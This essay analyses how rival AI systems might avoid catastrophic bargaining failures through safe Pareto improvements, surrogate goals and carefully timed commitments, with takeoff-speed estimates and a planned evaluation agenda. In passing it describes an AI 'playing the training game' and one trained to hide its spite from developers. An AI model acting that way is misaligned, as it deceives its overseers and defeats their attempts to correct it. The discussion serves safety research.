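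The countries agree to make this choice on paper first. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices together. A schedule they agreed on beforehand then determines what they actually do. It turns every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, 5 stays the same and −10 becomes −4. (The paper gives −5.5 for the last one, which doesn't fit the formula.) Since the incentives have the same structure as before, the countries should write down what they would otherwise have done, and neither ends up worse off.

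The extra value comes partly from lotteries over which country gets the whole passage. But if both write "navy", they have to flip a coin to choose between sharing the passage and fighting, because without some risk of war both would write "navy" more often. It is hard to imagine two governments starting a war because of a coin flip, although an outsider could at least see whether they had followed the result.

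This method can't help two parties if two or more of the outcomes they might otherwise reach are already efficient, because no such schedule then exists. That rules out Chicken, which has two efficient outcomes. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and neither can do better without the other doing worse. But if the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely SPIs apply.

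### Which commitments to delay

A party should usually wait before making a commitment that it might regret once it understood its rivals better, such as a fixed demand, a promise to punish anyone who refuses that demand, or a permanent choice between standards of fairness. But waiting may prevent an agreement that the party would accept now and refuse once it knew that it was ahead.

SPIs are good candidates for early commitment because they are meant to leave everyone's demands unchanged. Ideally, an AI should adopt a surrogate goal or a fallback first and settle its demands later. Resource-sharing deals fix part of the division, so early ones should probably be small or temporary. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that trying to prevent commitments that rule out SPIs could also delay commitments that would support them. An AI trained never to bind itself wouldn't start commitment races,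 but it also couldn't promise a weaker rival even 1 percent of the resources.

A fast takeoff leaves less time to make good commitments. Suppose that in a four-year takeoff, two powers can verify each other's promises after two years, and one of them passes a 92 percent chance of winning after three years. They have a year to agree on an even split. If the same events happen within three months, they have about three weeks. And if people need six months to install the verification equipment, the three-month takeoff is over before the powers can rely on each other's promises. They would then have to negotiate the terms beforehand and begin with promises they can already check.

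An AI with a clear lead from the start may have little reason to share resources with those behind it. But it can still prepare for rivals it might meet later by adopting a surrogate goal, which it could do on its own. Before it meets an equal, it will have had fewer occasions to make demands that might undermine that goal. Its developers would have to leave it free to adopt the goal, and it would have to delay its other bargaining commitments until it had done so.

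## Estimating the value of work now and choosing the work

A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct bargaining policies and reach good agreements, but it also makes a close rival less likely. A rough calculation can show when each effect matters more. The one below is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are assumed. It takes the value of work done now to be proportional to

P(comparable rivals) × P(bad lock-in before competent help) × share of prevention that only present work can supply.

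The chance of bad lock-in is conditional on comparable rivals existing. The share of prevention measures what work done now adds beyond what could be done later. If people and AI assistants could wait until takeoff begins and finish 80 percent of the useful work in time, only 20 percent depends on starting now, so the share is 0.2.

### Gradual and fast takeoff, early and late rivals

Suppose competent help arrives two steps of AI progress after commitment ability, where a step is again enough to make the previous generation of AI clearly inferior. The gap lasts two years at one step a year, but three months at eight steps a year.

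Suppose also that bad lock-ins happen at random during the gap, at a rate (the "hazard") of 10 percent a year. Doubling this for two years would give 20 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts a gap with two lock-ins twice. The chance of getting through the gap without any is e^(−hazard × length), so

P(bad lock-in) = 1 − e^(−hazard × length).

For two years this is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.181. For three months it is 1 − e^(−0.025), or 0.025.

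The lower figure is right if the danger grows with calendar time. If it grows with AI progress instead, each step is as dangerous in a fast takeoff as in a gradual one. The hazard is then 10 percent per step, so two steps again give 0.181, even though they take only three months.

For the other factors, we assume that comparable rivals exist early in 80 percent of gradual takeoffs but only 20 percent of fast ones, where a lead of a few months is worth more. We also assume that 20 percent of the prevention in a gradual takeoff, and 90 percent in a fast one, can come only from work done now.

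A leader with no early rivals may still bind itself badly and meet an equal later. If half of such leaders eventually meet one, the chance of late rivals is 10 percent in a gradual takeoff and 40 percent in a fast one. A leader with no rival in sight is under less pressure to commit, so suppose its hazard is a quarter as high. Its chance of a bad lock-in over two steps is then 1 − e^(−0.05), or 0.049.

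| Case | Comparable rivals | Bad lock-in before help | Only present work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, early rivals | 0.8 | 0.181 | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Gradual, late rivals | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Fast, early rivals, same hazard per step | 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.9 | 0.033 |
| Fast, late rivals, same hazard per step | 0.4 | 0.049 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Fast, early rivals, same hazard per year | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.004 |
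| Fast, late rivals, same hazard per year | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.9 | 0.002 |

These values are useful only for comparing cases. A value of 0.033 doesn't mean present work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3.3 percentage points. If all the work anyone could ever do would prevent one bad lock-in in ten, present work would cut the risk by about a third of a percentage point, and one researcher would contribute a small part of that.

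### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

With early rivals and the same hazard per step, the estimate for fast takeoff is slightly higher than the one for gradual takeoff, but the difference is too small to mean much. If present work supplies a quarter of the prevention in a gradual takeoff instead of a fifth, the gradual estimate rises to 0.036 and becomes the higher of the two. If nuclear weapons let countries that have fallen behind remain contenders, so that the chance of comparable rivals in a fast takeoff is 40 percent, the fast estimate rises to 0.065.

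It matters much more whether the danger grows with AI progress or with time. It probably grows with both, so we can split the hazard into a part that accrues per step of AI progress and a part that accrues per year. If we count only early rivals, work now is worth more under fast takeoff when more than about 86 percent of the hazard is per step. If we also count late rivals, the threshold falls to a little over half.

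Whether the hazard is per step or per year also determines how much a forecast of takeoff speed should change anyone's plans. Suppose one person gives fast takeoff a 10 percent chance and another gives it 90 percent. Counting early and late rivals together, the first should value present work at 0.032 and the second at 0.048 if the hazard is per step. If it is per year, those values are 0.028 and 0.009. Someone who becomes far more confident of a fast takeoff therefore has little reason to change their mind about how urgent the work is if the hazard is per step, but a strong reason to care less if it is per year.

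The assumption of a two-step gap is also doubtful. Good advisers may exist soon after AIs can bind themselves, but governments may need a year to test the advisers and agree to rely on them, however fast AI improves. If help arrives one year after commitment ability in every case, the gradual case with early rivals falls to 0.015. The fast case rises to 0.099 with the same hazard per step, because eight dangerous steps now fit into the gap. With the same hazard per year, it reaches 0.017, slightly more than the gradual case. Slow institutions can therefore make work more urgent in a fast takeoff than in a gradual one under either assumption about the hazard.

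If help arrives before commitment ability, there is no gap, and every value in the table is zero. Someone who thinks this is 60 percent likely should cut every value by 60 percent. The argument for leaving the work to AI assistants is strongest here, and no forecast of takeoff speed can refute it.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate gives every bad lock-in the same weight. A war between two powers that have each had centuries to expand could be far worse than one fought during takeoff. If it were ten times as bad and the hazard per step stayed the same, the late-rivals case in a fast takeoff would be worth 0.18, more than all the early cases together. The estimate also starts when AIs become able to make commitments, so it leaves out wars that break out earlier, such as a preventive attack by a government that fears being left behind.

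The estimate also leaves out what the work costs and how much one more person would add. Very few people work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which suggests that the next few could still make a noticeable difference. Of the eight fellows who joined the Center on Long-Term Risk in the summer of 2026, one worked on SPIs and six on the personalities of AI models. The group also planned a four-week online course on SPIs for August, at five to seven hours a week, partly to find people to hire. But some of these people could work on AI alignment in general instead, and they can't use the estimate to decide whether to do so.

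The work could also do harm. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of helping, a 20 percent chance of doing equal harm and a 20 percent chance of changing nothing. It is then worth 40 percent as much as a project that is sure to help by the same amount. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the project is worth nothing on average. This risk is a reason to choose narrow, easily reversed projects even if broader ones look more powerful.

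### Matching work to scenarios

The kinds of work have different deadlines, and some are much more useful in one scenario than in another:

| Work | When it has to be done | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for overseers | Before AIs gain commitment ability | Fast takeoff, with early or late rivals |
| Coarse shaping of preferences | Early in each system's training, before it becomes hard to correct | Any scenario in which alignment might fail |
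| Tests for commitments that rule out SPIs | Early enough to retrain a model that fails | Gradual takeoff with early rivals |
| Checklists for developers | Before developers fix the rules on self-modification and delegation | Fast takeoff, especially with late rivals |
| Preparing to hand research to AI | Before capable assistants arrive | Fast takeoff with early rivals |
| Basic theory | Mostly after capable assistants arrive | Gradual takeoff, or late rivals if the leader keeps its policy open |

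Guidance for overseers has to cover which commitments their AI should avoid, which it can safely make, and when it should ask. An AI can also bind itself only partially. It might, for instance, hand its later bargaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal while leaving its demands open.

Overseers would also have to decide what their AI may find out about its rivals. Suppose Alice wants to follow a careful conditional policy but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects her to see it and give in. She could refuse to receive news of his commitments until hers is ready, which would give him less reason to make them. But if Bob does the same, both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Overseers who first face this problem during a crisis are unlikely to handle it well.

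Only arguments like these support such guidance, since nobody has seen overseers use it in a real dispute between powerful AIs. But it takes little effort, and advice as simple as "leave your demands open until you have to choose" could help a leader with no rivals as much as one with several. It could backfire if rivals learn that an AI has orders to wait and move first because of it. Overseers might also apply the advice too broadly and block a useful promise, such as a small resource-sharing deal, so good guidance would specify when to stop waiting.

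Coarse shaping of preferences means changing an AI's training so that it becomes less spiteful or less fond of risk, without specifying how it should bargain. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested in 2022 that this might work even on an AI that ends up misaligned. The shaping would have to happen before the AI starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well because it has worked out what its trainers reward. After that, training may change how the AI acts without changing its preferences. Every new system has its own deadline, and a developer that misses it may be unable to make up for it later.

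The supporting evidence is indirect. In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published several papers on how AI models pick up some personality traits from training and not others, and it has since decided to concentrate on malevolent personalities. Developers may learn from this work which training data makes a model more vindictive, but they won't learn whether a model that is pleasant in ordinary conversation would stay peaceful in a struggle for power.

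Shaping could go wrong if developers remove an AI's willingness to refuse unfair offers along with its spite. Refusing can look spiteful because the bargainer hurts itself in order to hurt the other side, but rivals can exploit an AI that is never willing to do this. Training might also teach an AI to hide its spite, which would lead its developers to trust it more than they should.

### Testing models for commitments that rule out SPIs

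The tests in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda cover both what models do and how they reason. A model fails on behaviour if it makes or recommends a commitment that could prevent an SPI later, even at a user's request, or if it doesn't suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable.

Testers can give a model the definition of an SPI and ask whether a particular arrangement is one. They can also check whether it makes clear mistakes in reasoning about SPIs, such as rejecting one because it has misunderstood what the other side wants. A model can also fail by being overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, or by not looking for relevant information before a major decision. Rejecting an SPI isn't a failure in itself, since the model may have good reasons for doing so.

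The researchers plan to test models first in ordinary conversations, then in negotiations where AI agents delegate to subagents, and later in more elaborate settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. They also want to see whether giving a model good material about SPIs improves its performance. If it does, developers may be able to fix much of the problem by adding a few documents, without retraining the model.

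The focus on clear failures came partly from a February 2026 workshop, where people from outside the group stressed the value of testing for unambiguously bad behaviour. Since then, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) has described a workflow for the first tests and the steps that follow. This early work is so far more useful for designing tests than for judging how dangerous current models are, so it is too soon to include a failure rate in the estimate.

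The researchers think that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, so a test that finds none is hard to interpret. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 random prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. They can save effort by looking for prompts more likely to cause failures, but a failure found this way doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

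It is also unclear how much we can learn about much stronger models by testing today's. The Center on Long-Term Risk still expects practice with such tests to be useful in the long run, and thinks concrete examples will help when it talks to safety teams at AI companies. If the results are less informative than hoped, it plans to work more on theory and on preparing for AI-assisted research. That plan seems sensible to me, because the tests are most useful in a gradual takeoff, where developers have time to test a model, retrain it and test it again.

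The main danger is that developers use the tests too crudely and train a model to avoid useful commitments along with bad ones. This is partly why the researchers look for narrow failures rather than broad patterns in how a model bargains. Training directly on the test questions could also produce a model that gives the right answers but behaves no better.

### Checklists and preparation for AI assistants

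A checklist for developers could include simple questions, such as whether a ban on changing an AI's values would also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal after its overseers had died. To find such questions, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect scenarios in which early choices rule out SPIs. The scenarios could also supply material for the tests, so collecting them would be useful even if the checklist turned out to be a bad idea.

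The group also wants to write a short case for SPIs aimed at technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment. In it, the group would ask for precautions that are easy to adopt rather than major changes to how companies train AI. It would also discuss historical precedents, including single combat, in which two champions fight so that their armies don't have to, and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. These show that people have sometimes replaced a battle with something less destructive. The group acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. For example, the losing army could still attack after its champion fell.

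A checklist is useful in a fast takeoff because developers can apply it in an afternoon. It also suits the late-rivals case, where the most important task is keeping the leader from closing off options it will need later. But a company that has completed the checklist may believe it is safe when the real danger is a race to commit. Exceptions written to keep options open can also create loopholes for a misaligned AI, so safety staff should check each one before a company adopts it.

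**Preparing to hand research to AI** includes writing down well-defined open questions, collecting examples of good and bad AI help, and deciding how to judge the answers. Researchers can also find out which steps require an AI assistant to check with a person. The value of this preparation depends strongly on the pace of progress. If a prepared list of questions saves two weeks, it saves about 2 percent of a two-year gap but 15 percent of a three-month one.

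Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a much bigger handover, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that this handover is safest when AIs are only slightly more capable than it requires. If people follow this advice, the AIs that take over strategic decisions might be able to run a safety programme but still judge unfamiliar bargaining commitments poorly. Preparation for bargaining research would then be especially useful, because it would make up for some of what the AIs lack.

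Better models may soon make today's ways of working with AI obsolete, so DiGiovanni's group is looking for problems that better models won't solve by themselves, such as unclear standards of quality. The group's benchmark could help companies train AIs that are better at conceptual reasoning in general, including reasoning that makes them more dangerous. For now, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to keep the benchmark for its own use and not offer it to companies as a training target.

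### How widely SPIs apply

SPIs can prevent little harm if they rarely exist. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* reports how often various kinds of SPI exist in randomly generated games. The researchers generated 50,000 two-player games of each size, from three options per player to nine, and drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. They removed options that were worse than another whatever the other player did, then checked whether the players could agree on an SPI:

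| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI |
|---|---|
| New instructions for their delegates | 6.4% |
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% |
| Choosing on paper first | 9.0% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% |
| Choosing on paper, and destroying some of their own gains | 10.6% |
| New instructions for their delegates, with payments | 12.1% |
| Choosing on paper, with payments | 46.3% |

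Choosing on paper works as it did in the dispute over the sea passage, where each country wrote down "navy" or "announcement" and a schedule turned their choices into real actions. Payments help so much because the players can take the real outcome with the largest total payoff and then divide that total to match the schedule.

The 46 percent figure overstates how useful this kind of SPI is. Only one player can gain from it in 71 percent of the games that have one. Both can gain in about 13 percent of all games, and in most of those they prefer different SPIs, so they have to bargain over which one to choose. Payments make this harder because they let the players fight over how to divide the gain.

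An SPI can also exist without making the worst outcome much better. For example, in one version of Chicken, A gets 6 and B gets 1 if only B swerves, but A gets 1 and B gets 5 if only A swerves. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. With payments, the players can turn each of A's payoffs *v* into 0.8*v* + 1.2 while leaving B's unchanged. A then gets −6 from a crash instead of −9, but B still gets −9.

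B can't gain here because of the outcome that gives A 6 and B 1. That outcome has the largest total in the game, so neither player can get more there unless the other gets less, and B's payoff has to stay at 1. To keep B's incentives the same, any schedule has to stretch or squeeze all of B's payoffs around 1. Since B has payoffs both above and below 1, either change would make B worse off in at least one outcome.

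If the game is symmetric, so that a driver who goes straight gets 5 and one who swerves gets 1, payments between the drivers don't help. The researchers suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers agree never to actually crash, whatever they write down, and sell the outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "go straight". If the outsider expects each of them to write this one time in six, the security pays out one time in 36 and is worth ⅔, so each driver gains ⅓ from selling it. When it pays out, nobody has crashed, but the drivers owe so much that each ends up with −9.

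That would be much better than a real war, because the outsider receives what the war would have destroyed. But someone would have to make two powerful AIs pay a ruinous debt. The paper assumes that the players can make binding joint commitments and that payments are unlimited and lose no value when transferred. Real AIs might be fighting over things that no payment could replace.

The order of commitments matters here too, because the drivers must sell the security before they make any other commitments. Otherwise, they could raise its price by first binding themselves to drive recklessly. An AI that makes its demands first might therefore be unable to use this arrangement later. The drivers also mustn't learn anything about each other from the price.

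Random games are a rough guide at best to disputes between AIs. Few of them resemble a war, in which one outcome is terrible for everyone. The percentages also depend on the range of game sizes, and the comparison leaves out renegotiation programs, which work differently. I take the results as evidence that SPIs depend heavily on which commitments the parties can make, but not as an estimate of how many real conflicts SPIs could prevent.

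Most work of this kind can wait for AI assistants. The main experiment took about 17 hours on a laptop, and an assistant good at mathematics could probably try many more kinds of games and commitments. It is more urgent to settle whether an AI has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments, because developers could get the order wrong before anyone knows it matters. But if researchers persuade companies to rely on a premature result whose assumptions don't hold, the companies might lock in an arrangement that fails when they need it.

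### Signs that should change the estimate

The estimate should change most in response to evidence about whether competent help or commitment ability comes first. If AI advisers reliably catch subtle flaws in proposed commitments while AIs still can't bind themselves, there may never be a period when AIs can make binding commitments without competent help, and work on bargaining becomes much less urgent. If the advisers arrive one step after commitment ability instead of two, the value in the gradual case with early rivals falls from 0.029 to 0.015. The estimate should rise if AIs start controlling large assets through programs they can't change while models still fail simple tests of judgement about commitments.

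Records of near misses could show whether the danger accumulates with AI progress or with time. Companies and governments could log every case in which their AI systems made incompatible demands or came close to a serious clash. If each new generation of AI produced about as many cases as the last, even as generations got shorter, that would support a constant hazard per step of progress and raise the estimate for a fast takeoff. A steady number of cases per year would support the lower estimate. Analysts would have to adjust for the growing number of AIs in use, which could produce more cases even if each AI was no more dangerous.

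The gap between rivals is worth tracking in steps as well as in months, because early rivals become less likely as the gap in ability grows. In the fast case with the same hazard per step, lowering the chance of early rivals from 20 to 10 percent reduces the total for early and late rivals from 0.050 to 0.036. The total falls by less than half because a leader without early rivals may still bind itself and meet an equal later.

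Better transparency between AIs should usually lower the estimated value of work now. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that transparency gives agents their own reasons to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. A method for rival AIs to inspect one another would therefore be good news, provided it came before they could make binding commitments. But if AIs can prove simple threats long before they can prove how they would respond to a peaceful offer, better transparency should raise the estimate.

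If the tests of current models show that a short document about SPIs is enough to prevent most clear failures, the remaining work is mainly to make sure that developers use it, and there is less need for new research. If models keep making the same mistakes after reading it, even as they improve at mathematics and programming, it is harder to trust that ordinary progress will produce good advisers in time.
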